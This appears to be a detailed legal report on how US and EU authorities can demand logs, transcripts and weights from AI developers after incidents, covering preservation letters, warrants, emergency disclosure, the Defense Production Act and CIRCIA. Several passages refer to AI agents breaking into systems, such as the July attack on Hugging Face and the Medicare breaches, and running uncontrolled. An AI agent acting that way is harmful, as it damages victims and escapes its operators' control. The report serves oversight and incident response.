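Civil liberties groups object to how investigators use preservation letters. The ACLU's *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* argues that forced copying is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, and so requires probable cause and a real likelihood that the evidence will otherwise disappear. The ACLU also complains that investigators preserve huge numbers of accounts just in case, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant. An official can reduce the risk of a challenge by limiting the request to one account and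 a few days, and by noting when the logs would expire.

It is less clear whether the letter works for a developer's internal records, which were what mattered in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. The phrase "records and other evidence in its possession" is broad enough to include training runs and even weights. But it appears in a statute about customers' communications, and OpenAI's policy commits it only to preserving user data. A federal agency should write separately to the company's general counsel, listing the internal runs, checkpoints and server images it wants kept. This second letter can cite 18 U.S.C. 1519, which makes destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Section 1519 can apply before the agency has served any subpoena. Other preservation demands, such as the European Commission's retention order to X and civil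 court orders against OpenAI, rest on different powers.

### What a subpoena reaches and what needs a warrant

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may give the government about its customers and sets out the legal process that overrides the restriction.

| Material | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details, session times and network addresses | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one |
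| Other records without content, such as the time and size of each API call | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| Prompts, outputs and uploaded files | A warrant, in practice |
| The developer's own internal runs, test results and weights | Whatever the agency's own statute requires; the Act doesn't protect them |

The Act is older than the web, and its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, clearly requires a warrant only for communications that a provider has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for material held by a remote computing service, the Act would let an agency use a subpoena if it notified the customer. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant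 for stored email. In practice, large technology companies have insisted on a warrant for content ever since, and OpenAI's policy also requires one.

This is a serious obstacle for a civil regulator, which can't apply for a criminal search warrant. If a customer's agent causes an accident, the regulator can subpoena the developer for the customer's name but not the conversation. The regulator can then seek the conversation from the customer, because the Act restricts only the provider. The customer can also consent to disclosure, which lets the developer hand over the content. In the Epoch AI case, Trajectory Labs could have given Google permission on the first day. Consent is probably the fastest lawful route when the operator is a victim of its own agent and not a suspect.

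### Whether the Act covers chatbots and agents

All this assumes that an AI developer is a provider under the Act. A provider runs an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive electronic communications, or a remote computing service, which offers computer storage or processing to the public. Congress wrote these definitions with email and rented computers in mind, and Pervaiz (2026) examines how they apply to AI.

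Most specialists think that the Act applies. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, rejects the objection that someone typing to a chatbot isn't communicating with anybody. She writes that courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end, and have treated search queries as content. She also cites an argument by the surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell that Congress meant to protect material people upload for processing, whether or not a second person is involved. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably count as both kinds of provider.

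The federal government seems to agree, but the evidence is weak. A warrant that Homeland Security Investigations obtained for OpenAI's records cited the Act, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template for email warrants.

The opposing argument depends on what the company does with the data. The Act protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorized to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use their customers' messages for their own business. A legal analysis at Lawfare, which counts AI prompts as content, criticizes the ruling as gutting the Act's protections. The court's reasoning could also apply to a developer that trains its models on customers' chats, though one that promises businesses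 not to do so would have a better defense. Higher courts may have acted on the ruling since, so its current status needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Agents make the question harder because one task can pass through the developer's model, a cloud host and several outside tools, and each company may count as a different kind of provider or not as a provider at all. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might find that users of layered agents or third-party plug-ins have no reasonable expectation of privacy, because so many companies can see the data. That would weaken the constitutional argument for requiring a warrant, even where the Act still applied.

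If a service falls outside the Act, an agency might be able to obtain prompts and outputs with a subpoena, subject to the Fourth Amendment, and the developer could volunteer them without an emergency. But the preservation letter would also lose its legal force, since section 2703(f) binds only providers. An agency that has sent such a letter will find it awkward to argue later that the recipient isn't a provider. Officials should assume that they need a warrant for customers' content, because that is the safer reading of the Act and the one OpenAI applies. xAI, the developer of Grok, has a looser policy, which lists a subpoena among the kinds of legal process it may accept.

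### Asking for emergency disclosure

Under section 2702(b)(8), reproduced by FindLaw, a provider may give content to the government without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The same test applies to records without content, according to a GPO edition of the Code. The provider decides whether the test is met, and the government can't compel disclosure under this section.

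The danger has to be physical. An agent changing the doses in a hospital's medication system would qualify, but one stealing credentials from a software company probably wouldn't. If a customer had run the July attack on Hugging Face, the emergency exception would have been of little use. Two other exceptions might have helped. A provider may disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property, and it may give police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

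OpenAI's policy requires an official making an emergency request to give contact details, describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, specify the records and the period, and say how the data would prevent the harm. An agency can draft most of this in advance. The explanation about time needs care, because a judge can sometimes grant a warrant the same day.

The companies' transparency reports give some idea of how likely a request is to succeed. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page, and the Anthropic report, which was still the latest that Anthropic listed in July 2026. "Answered" means that the company disclosed some data.

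| Company and period | Emergency requests | Requests for content | Requests for other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 (1 answered) | 13 (10 answered) | 57 (43 answered) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 (1 answered) | 75 (62 answered) | 224 (146 answered) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | 146 | 620 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 2 (2 answered) | 20 (7 answered) |

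In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of demands for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. The numbers are small, and they don't show why the other nine failed. Some may have described no real emergency, or named accounts that OpenAI couldn't find. Most of these requests probably came from ordinary police work, not AI incidents. Even so, an official shouldn't count on emergency disclosure, so it makes sense to send the request and start the warrant application at the same time. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in that half-year, covering 29 accounts, so government agencies already use preservation letters with AI developers.

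### Voluntary sharing when nobody is in physical danger

Much of what other potential victims need, such as network addresses and malicious code, contains no private conversations. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share this information and lets them give "cyber threat indicators" to the government or other companies despite any other law, including the Stored Communications Act. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control or the harm an incident caused. The company must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

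In return, nobody can sue the company for sharing in line with the law. Sharing doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, the material is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and regulators generally can't use it to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities. For immunity from lawsuits, a company normally has to send its indicators to the federal government through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that emails the FBI directly may lose that immunity, though it keeps the other protections.

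The 2015 law suits the part of the first demand that is meant to warn others, but it is much less useful for finding out why the model behaved as it did. A complete agent transcript, a safety test or a set of weights goes well beyond what is needed to identify a threat. The government also can't use the law to force a company to share information.

The protection lasts until December 11, 2026, so an official should check whether Congress has extended it before promising it to anyone. The law has lapsed once, during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. If it lapses again, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have to examine each disclosure under the older statutes, which takes time.

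### Search warrants

An officer with a finished affidavit showing probable cause can get a warrant the same day, because Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows the judge to consider the application by telephone or other reliable electronic means. No officer has to be at the provider's premises when it retrieves the data. The warrant usually sets the date by which the provider must answer, so the evidence may not arrive the same day. OpenAI asks for that date if the papers don't make it clear.

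Investigators have already obtained chatbot logs this way. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Slides from a Stanford course describe that as a stalking case involving harassing messages and swatting (false emergency calls that send armed police to a victim's home). In the Homeland Security case, investigators didn't know the suspect's identity, but they knew of a particular prompt and its response, and wanted the account behind them.

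The second approach would suit many AI incidents, in which the victim has the attacker's commands but not their name. An official could ask the developer which account generated a distinctive piece of code found on the victim's server. If the text is less distinctive, the search may identify many innocent people, and Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse such broad "reverse" warrants. Under OpenAI's policy, a demand must identify the account unambiguously, which gives the company a ground for refusing. Pfefferkorn points to Google, where warrants for every phone in a given area grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. The Supreme Court took up such warrants in *Chatrie*. A commentary by Best Lawyers says that the Court's reasoning extends to chat logs, although its holding doesn't.

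### The EU's production orders

Since August 18, 2026, a judge or investigator in one EU country has been able to send an order directly to a service provider in another, without going through that country's courts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, gives the provider 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data is stored. Penalties can reach 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

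An emergency means an imminent threat to somebody's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure also counts if disrupting it would create such a threat, for example by cutting off basic supplies. This definition is somewhat broader than the American test, but the bigger difference is that a covered provider has to answer, whereas in the United States it may decline.

Production orders are available only in criminal proceedings about a specific offense that has already taken place. A safety regulator can't issue one to investigate an accident, and a prosecutor can't issue one just because an agent might attack a power grid. A judge has to issue or approve an order for prompts and outputs, and the offense must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Attacks on information systems qualify even if the maximum is lower. The proceedings can also concern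 an offense for which a company is liable.

The eight-hour deadline stops if the order contains obvious errors or too little information. It stays on hold until the issuing authority corrects the order, and the authority has up to five days to reply. When the order seeks content, the authority often has to notify the provider's host country as well. The provider ordinarily then waits up to 10 days for that country to object. In an emergency, the provider has to send the data without waiting, and the host country has 96 hours to object. If it does, the investigators may have to delete the data or limit its use.

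A European Preservation Order requires data to be kept for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Unlike the US letter, it normally needs prior approval from a judge or prosecutor. In an emergency, an investigating authority may issue the order first and seek approval within 48 hours, if its national law allows this in similar domestic cases. A production order also requires the recipient to preserve the data on receipt, so an authority ready to demand the data doesn't need a separate preservation order.

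Whether an AI developer has to obey depends on the service it provides. The Regulation covers communications services, services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service. It doesn't mention chatbots, but there is a good argument that it covers those that save conversations and uploaded files, as well as platforms that host customers' agents and their transcripts. It probably doesn't cover a bare API under a zero-retention contract. The binding article treats storage as a separate ground for coverage. Developers may cite a passage in the preamble that excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider, but in EU law a preamble can't override an article.

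The Regulation also covers only data about services offered in the EU. It would not have covered the internal runs behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and it appears not to cover weights either. It does not require providers to decrypt data, so it is less useful when customers hold the encryption keys to their own logs.

Orders for data about OpenAI's European users would go to Ireland, where the subsidiary that serves them is based. In a policy that took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI tells authorities outside Ireland to use mutual legal assistance (requests from one government to another), with some exceptions. A valid production order would bypass that slower route. If the data is in the United States, OpenAI may still object that American law forbids giving content to a foreign government.

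Early accounts of the new system mostly describe missing preparations, and don't report any orders to AI developers. On the system's first day, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* had warned that many countries lacked the necessary laws or hadn't chosen the authorities that would handle orders. A prosecutor who wants to rely on the eight-hour deadline should check, ideally before an emergency, whether both countries can transmit and process the order.

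## Surveys and subpoenas under the Defense Production Act

The Stored Communications Act does not cover a developer's internal runs, test results and weights, so a US agency needs its own power to demand them. One of the broadest is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in the interest of national defense. Section 705 applies to any person, not only defense contractors, and requires neither suspicion of a crime nor a judge's approval. The government used it to question AI developers in 2024. But an inquiry into an accident may not fit the law's purpose, and the power is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

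### What the government can require

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president can act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so an ordinary letter is enough to start.

| Power | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Obtain information | Ask whether the developer's systems contacted a list of addresses, and which model was behind the connections |
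| Require reports | Get a list of newly discovered victims every day |
| Require record-keeping | Stop routine deletion, and make the developer record things it had not been recording |
| Inspect books, records, other writings, premises or property | Watch engineers calculate the hash of a weights file |
| Take sworn testimony | Question the engineer who has read the logs |

An agency could use the record-keeping power in section 705 to fill the gaps left by the preservation letter. It could require the developer to keep the logs of its internal runs and to start recording the time of each action an AI agent takes, since the transcripts of the July attack lacked these times.

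A developer doesn't have to bring its original records to the agency if it supplies a copy before the deadline and someone at the company certifies under oath that the copy is true. A certified export of the logs is usually more useful to investigators than the original server. The developer can also agree with the agency on a written statement of what the records contain, which for weights could give the file's hash and location. Anyone who receives a subpoena can bring a lawyer and make a record of their own testimony, so a sworn interview will take longer to arrange than a phone call with an engineer.

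Section 705 also lets the developer request confidential treatment for what it hands over. Nobody may then publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for a year. The rule should reassure a company worried about its trade secrets, but it also makes warning other victims harder. An official who wants to circulate a list of stolen credentials should ask the developer to send it separately, without a confidentiality request.

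It is unclear whether passing the information to another federal agency counts as disclosure. From 1953 to 1992, an extra paragraph in the section covered information collected by the Korean War price-control office and expressly barred its disclosure to most other agencies. The general rule has no such wording, which is some evidence that agencies may share what they receive.

Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal statute on fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, probably raises the maximum fine to $200,000 for a company. Neither amount would worry a large developer. OpenAI, for example, was spending more than $10,000 every half hour on its search for past misbehavior. The threat of prison for individual employees, or of a court order, is likely to matter more.

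### Whether it reaches logs and weights

Logs are the easiest material to fit within the Act's terms, because an electronic record of what a system did is a record in the ordinary sense of the word and is also information. The restrictions on customers' prompts and outputs still apply.

Weights are harder to fit under section 705. A weights file contains information, but a court could read "information" to mean facts that a person reports, not the product itself. A trillion learned numbers are also hard to describe as a "writing". "Property" fits better, since developers treat weights as a trade secret and keep them on machines they own or rent. However, section 705 lets officials inspect property and doesn't mention taking it away or keeping a copy.

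The enforcement provisions also suit inspection better than transfer. When somebody defies a subpoena, a district court can order them to testify or produce documents, and the subpoena clause lists no other orders. To enforce an inspection, the government would probably rely on section 706, which lets a court order compliance with any provision of the Act.

An agency therefore has a strong case for demanding facts about the weights, such as the exact version, the hash and the names of those who had access. It has a reasonable case for watching tests on the developer's premises, though the developer might object that running a model goes beyond inspecting it. If it did, the agency could ask the developer to run the tests and report the results. The agency has a weak case for demanding a copy of the weights.

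Section 705 covers more than developers. In the Epoch AI case, an official could have sent questions on the same day to Google, Trajectory Labs and any cloud host involved. But section 713, as published by GovInfo, limits the Act to the United States, its territories and the District of Columbia. An American company probably can't avoid a demand by storing its logs abroad, because the duty falls on the company. A foreign developer with no US business is likely out of the Act's reach.

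### Whether an incident fits the purpose

The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Defense Production Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An AI agent that breaks into a website doesn't violate the Act, so an official can't justify an inquiry into the break-in as enforcement and has to connect it to an industry study or some other function under the Act.

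The Act's definition of national defense, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), includes military production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. It would easily cover a contractor's AI agent running uncontrolled on a Pentagon system or an attack on a power grid. The Hugging Face intrusion is a less obvious fit. The government would have to argue that the military depends on AI developers, and that a developer unable to control its models is an unreliable supplier.

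A judge might conclude that an agency investigating an incident was using an industry study as a pretext, because these studies normally assess what an industry can produce, not what one company's system did over a particular weekend. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that carries them out, describes their purpose as benchmarking industry performance and raising awareness of declining manufacturing capabilities. It usually does them at the request of the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and similar bodies.

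The wording of the official purpose can reduce this risk. For example, it could read, "This study will assess whether US developers of AI models used for national defense can detect, contain and reconstruct unauthorized activity by those models. It covers network logs, evaluation logs and safeguard settings for July 1 to July 20."

That purpose would support questions about alarms, logs, safeguards and response times, including at a single developer used as a case study. It would be much weaker support for a demand for the name of a customer whose AI agent had attacked somebody, so an ordinary criminal subpoena is safer for getting that name.

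### Who can issue the demand

Section 705 gives the power to the president. In 2012, President Obama delegated it through Executive Order 13603 to the heads of agencies, who can delegate it further within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security bases its surveys on section 705 and section 104 of the order, as it explained in a notice published by GovInfo when it wrote its survey rules in 2015.

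The order may not delegate the power to issue subpoenas for industry studies. Its section 802, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, gives agency heads subpoena power for part II (priority contracts), part III (expanding production) and section 702 (side deals in arms sales). The list omits part I, which contains section 104, the Bureau's basis for its studies. A developer could argue that the president therefore never delegated subpoena power for them. The government could answer that the list may be incomplete, since it begins with "shall include", or that a particular study supports work under part II or III. The president could remove the doubt by amending the order, which needs no vote in Congress and is best done before an incident.

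Before the agency sends anything, a competent authority must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the agency must make sure that no other federal body already has adequate and authoritative data. In July, an official would have had to ask the FBI what Hugging Face had given it. Because that material came from the victim, the official could not have used it to answer questions about OpenAI's internal runs. These steps might take an afternoon if the agency has a standard statement of purpose and a list of contacts at other agencies, but could easily take a week if it doesn't.

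### From the survey letter to the court

The Bureau's procedure is in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It normally goes as follows:

1. The Bureau sends a survey, or another request for information, with a letter that sets the deadline.
2. The recipient answers or asks for more time. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks, though the recipient can ask again.
3. If the recipient doesn't answer properly, the Bureau can issue a subpoena.
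4. If the recipient defies the subpoena, the government asks a federal district court to order compliance. Disobeying that order is contempt of court.

Neither section 705 nor part 702 sets a minimum response time. The Bureau could therefore ask for answers within six hours, though a court might find such a deadline unreasonable. Section 705 also doesn't require the Bureau to send a survey before a subpoena. If the Bureau expects resistance, starting with a subpoena would avoid a round of letters.

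Extensions could undo the benefit of a short deadline. Suppose the Bureau had asked OpenAI on July 21, the day the company disclosed its role, for answers by July 22. A two-week extension would have moved the deadline to August 5. If the company had then missed it and received a subpoena giving it another week, the Bureau could have gone to court on August 12. Thirty days of litigation would have ended on September 11, more than two weeks after OpenAI published its own technical report.

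The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to grant an extension. Under its rules, the recipient must reasonably need the time and be making reasonable progress, and the delay must not jeopardize the timely completion of the Bureau's assessment. When an attack may still be going on, the Bureau can easily justify a refusal. It could also grant extra time for full transcripts but keep the original deadline for network addresses and model versions.

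Section 706 gives the government a faster option, which is to ask a court for a temporary restraining order or injunction against a company that has broken the Act or is about to. The government doesn't have to post a bond. Such an order could help if a developer was about to delete logs it had been told to keep. The attorney general controls all litigation under the Act, so the Bureau would first have to persuade the Justice Department to bring the case.

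### How the Paperwork Reduction Act can slow a survey

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The process ordinarily includes a 60-day public comment period followed by a 30-day one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a general clearance for its industry surveys and went through both rounds of comment to renew it. Its notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, estimates that 28,000 respondents will spend an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in all. An AI survey that fit within this clearance might avoid a new comment period, but the Bureau would be wise to settle that with OMB in advance.

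Under OMB's regulations, a request to fewer than ten companies is still presumed to involve ten or more if it is addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry. Only a handful of US companies train the most capable models, so a letter to all of them could trigger the presumption. This could be a problem in a case like July's, when an official would have needed to ask several developers at once.

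The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply to an investigation of specific people or companies once the agency has opened a case file on them. This exemption suits a demand to a known developer, but it is hard to combine with section 705, because an official who has called the inquiry an industry study to satisfy that section will struggle to call it an investigation of one company to qualify for the exemption. It is simpler to write only to the few developers the evidence points to and tailor the questions to each.

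Alternatively, the head of the agency can request emergency clearance, asking OMB to approve the questions by a particular date, if the normal process is likely to cause public harm or if an unanticipated event has occurred. The approval can last up to 180 days. The agency could draft the request and the questions before any incident and fill in the details when one occurs. It should not skip clearance, because a person generally can't be penalized for ignoring a federal survey that lacks a valid OMB control number.

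### The 2024 surveys of AI developers

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information about the most powerful AI models. The order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies with models above the threshold had to report their training plans, who possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order did not require them to hand over the weights themselves. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters.

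The Bureau sent its first surveys in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule with these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline in the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Company notifies the Bureau of relevant training or computing clusters | Every quarter |
| Company answers the Bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Company corrects an incomplete or inaccurate answer | 14 days |
| Company answers requests for clarification | 7 days |

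These deadlines suit routine supervision. If the Bureau had sent questions on July 21, 2026 under this rule, the answers would have been due on August 20, six days before OpenAI published its report. The rule would still have helped in an emergency, because the Bureau would already have known which companies had relevant models, where the weights were stored and whom to call.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That ended the instruction to collect the information, and no final rule followed. Section 705 and Executive Order 13603 remained in place, so the Commerce Department kept the power to collect such information.

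The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, had criticized the surveys, as had the National Taxpayers Union and Republican members of Congress. They mainly objected that Congress had passed the Act to get essential goods produced, and that the administration was using it to regulate a new technology without new legislation. They thought the reporting duty amounted to regulation because it had no end date and most of the companies it covered sold nothing to the military.

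Lawyers who considered the surveys lawful relied mainly on the text of Section 705, which mentions industry studies, applies to any person and doesn't require a declared emergency. Collecting facts about an industry is also less intrusive than telling it what to build. On this reading, the government may need to know what AI developers can do before it can judge whether to rely on them for defense.

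No court had ruled on the question before the revocation. The defenders have the better argument about a one-time survey of capabilities and security, which is close to what Congress described in 2003. The critics' argument is stronger against an incident inquiry, where the official wants to know what went wrong at one company and may later want to punish it.

### Why Title I is a different power

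News stories about the Defense Production Act and AI often concern Title I, which lets the government require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. In February 2026 the Defense Department raised the possibility of using it against Anthropic, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude.

A Title I order could at most make a developer supply its model to the government. It would not require the developer to explain an incident, produce logs or let an engineer testify. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier can generally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a company that offers its model only as a service could generally reject an order for the weights. An official who wants information should therefore cite section 705 alone, because citing Title I as well would give the company another legal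 question to dispute.

### When the power expires

Most of the Act has an expiry date. Congress has reauthorized provisions of it at least 53 times since 1950, with at least two lapses in the past 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The more recent lapse began after September 30, 2025. In November, Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defense law extended it again, to September 30, 2026, according to the report's 2026 update.

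A stopgap funding law extended the Defense Production Act for a third time. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces September 30 with December 11, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the laws the bill extended. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

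Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break on November 30 without a plan to fund the government past December 11. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said that another stopgap seemed inevitable and that the White House had suggested one running through March 31. A stopgap would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included a separate clause, as it did in September. An official should check for that clause before relying on section 705 after December 11.

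### Whether section 705 survives expiry

The president can use the powers in section 705 "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, these words would let the government send demands until December 2028 even if Congress did nothing.

Section 717, the termination clause, seems to contradict them. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, which still gives the old date of September 30, 2025, shows that the clause ends the subchapter containing section 705, except for three listed sections that do not include 705. If section 705 ends on December 11, so does its two-year extension.

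The government could reply that this reading makes the two-year phrase meaningless. Courts try to give effect to every part of a statute, and they often let a specific rule about one power prevail over a general rule about a whole subchapter. The company could answer that Congress has exempted other sections but left section 705 off the list. The company seems to have the stronger textual argument, but the result is uncertain.

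Even if the government won, the information would still have to serve the administration of the Act. For two years after expiry, the government could plausibly audit old contracts or investigate earlier violations, but it would find it harder to justify a new industry study about an incident that happened after most of the Act had ended.

The government has a stronger case for enforcing a demand sent before the Act terminates, depending on when the response is due. Section 706 preserves lawsuits over any liability or offense that arose before termination. If a developer had to answer by December 10 and refused, the government could argue that the violation had already happened, and sue after termination. If the answer was due on December 18, the developer might argue that it had broken no rule while the Act was in force. An agency that needs information in early December should therefore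 set a response date before the 11th, at least for the most important items.

The Defense Production Act's lapse in 2025 offers only limited guidance on surveys. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, but could arguably place new orders under certain existing ones. That argument depends on a clause protecting contracts and other obligations. A survey letter is neither a contract nor a payment, so the clause probably wouldn't protect it.

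### What H.R. 7688 would change

A longer renewal is before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. It would renumber section 705 as section 305 and make several changes to it:

| Subject | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for demanding information | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | Necessary |
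| Industry studies | Information sought in order to perform the study | Information essential to perform the study |
| Maximum fine in the section | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific rule | The government can't use the section to obtain it |

The narrower wording would give developers more grounds to object. An official could no longer rely on the president's discretion and would need to show why each item was necessary. This should be easy for a list of addresses and model versions, but it might not be for a million pages of transcripts.

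The ban on sensitive personal information could cause more delay. The bill defines such information broadly, as personal information whose loss or unauthorized disclosure could cause somebody substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Logs often contain it by accident. For example, an agent that broke into a health database might copy patients' records into its transcript. Somebody would have to use software and some checking to remove them before the developer could send the logs. An official could reduce the delay by asking first for the fields that contain no personal data.

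The bill would also send all civil challenges to actions under the Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so a developer could not choose a court in its home state. It would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters but would not apply that limit to the information power. The phrase about two more years would stay, and the section would still not be on the list of exceptions, so the conflict over expiry would remain.

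The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August 13. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill with wording similar to that of H.R. 7688. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that Congress had not yet finished the defense bill in late October. The previous year's defense bill extended the Act, so this one could too.

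## Requests and subpoenas under the US cyber incident reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious breaches to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. If a company fails to report, CISA will be able to question it and then subpoena it. Unlike section 705, the law has no expiry date, but its reporting duties haven't started yet. A company whose AI agent breaks into another firm usually won't have to report the breach, because the duty will fall on the victim.

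### What CISA can compel today

CISA can't yet compel anything under CIRCIA, because nobody is covered until its final rule takes effect. Under the U.S. Code, CISA has to write that rule, which sets the dates when the law's duties start and defines "covered entity" and "covered cyber incident". CISA has an older subpoena power, but can use it only to identify the owners of vulnerable internet-connected systems so that it can warn them.

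CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. It then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* (2026). It also missed a September target. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). News outlets had not reported the rule's publication by December 4.

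Such a review can take up to 90 days, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). A 90-day review would end on December 30. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. An official should check the effective date as well as the publication date, since the duties may start some time after publication.

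In the meantime, CISA can ask for a voluntary report. Any company can file one through CISA's website, using a form that the agency expanded in November. CIRCIA exempts these reports from freedom-of-information laws, keeps them out of court evidence and preserves trade-secret protection. These protections appear to apply already, because only the compulsory duties depend on the rule. They could be useful if the 2015 information-sharing law lapses on December 11.

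### What companies will have to report and keep

A covered company will have to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. It will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack wasn't serious enough to count as a covered incident. It must also send updates promptly when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

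The 72 hours don't start until the company has that belief, so a company that hasn't noticed a breach owes no report. Congress barred CISA from requiring an incident report any earlier, so the agency can't shorten the period in an emergency.

The proposed report covers much of what other potential victims need. CISA would ask for the dates of the incident, the systems affected, the weaknesses exploited, samples of any malicious software and anything that identifies the attacker. The company would have to provide only the information it has. If the rule had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, the company could have reported an unidentified agent system on July 16 and added OpenAI's name after July 20. CISA would have had 24 hours to pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies. An agency with its own power over OpenAI could have used that information to write a demand.

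The preservation duty would be a large improvement on the 90-day letter. Under the proposal, a covered company would have to keep relevant logs, network traffic records, copies of computer memory and forensic reports for at least two years after its last required report. The duty would begin as soon as the company reasonably believed that a covered incident had occurred, without any request from an official. It wouldn't require the company to create records it doesn't have, and it would apply only to the company that must report. After an intrusion, the victim would therefore have to keep its logs, but the developer could go on deleting its agents' transcripts unless another law or order stopped it.

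### From a missed report to a court order

Section 681d of title 6, as published by GovInfo, sets out how CISA can pursue a covered company that hasn't reported. The proposed section 226.14 adds procedural details, including an appeal. Counting from the moment the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, the earliest times are:

| Step | Earliest time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
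| Report falls due | Hour 72 | The company reports, or misses the deadline |
| Request for information | Just after hour 72 | CISA explains why it thinks the company failed to report and asks for information |
| Subpoena | Hour 144 | The director of CISA can issue one if the company hasn't answered or its answer is inadequate |
| Referral | After the company fails to comply with the subpoena | The director asks the attorney general to sue |
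| Court order | No fixed time | A federal district court orders the company to comply |
| Contempt | After the company disobeys | The court punishes the company |

The wait before a subpoena comes from two periods of three days:

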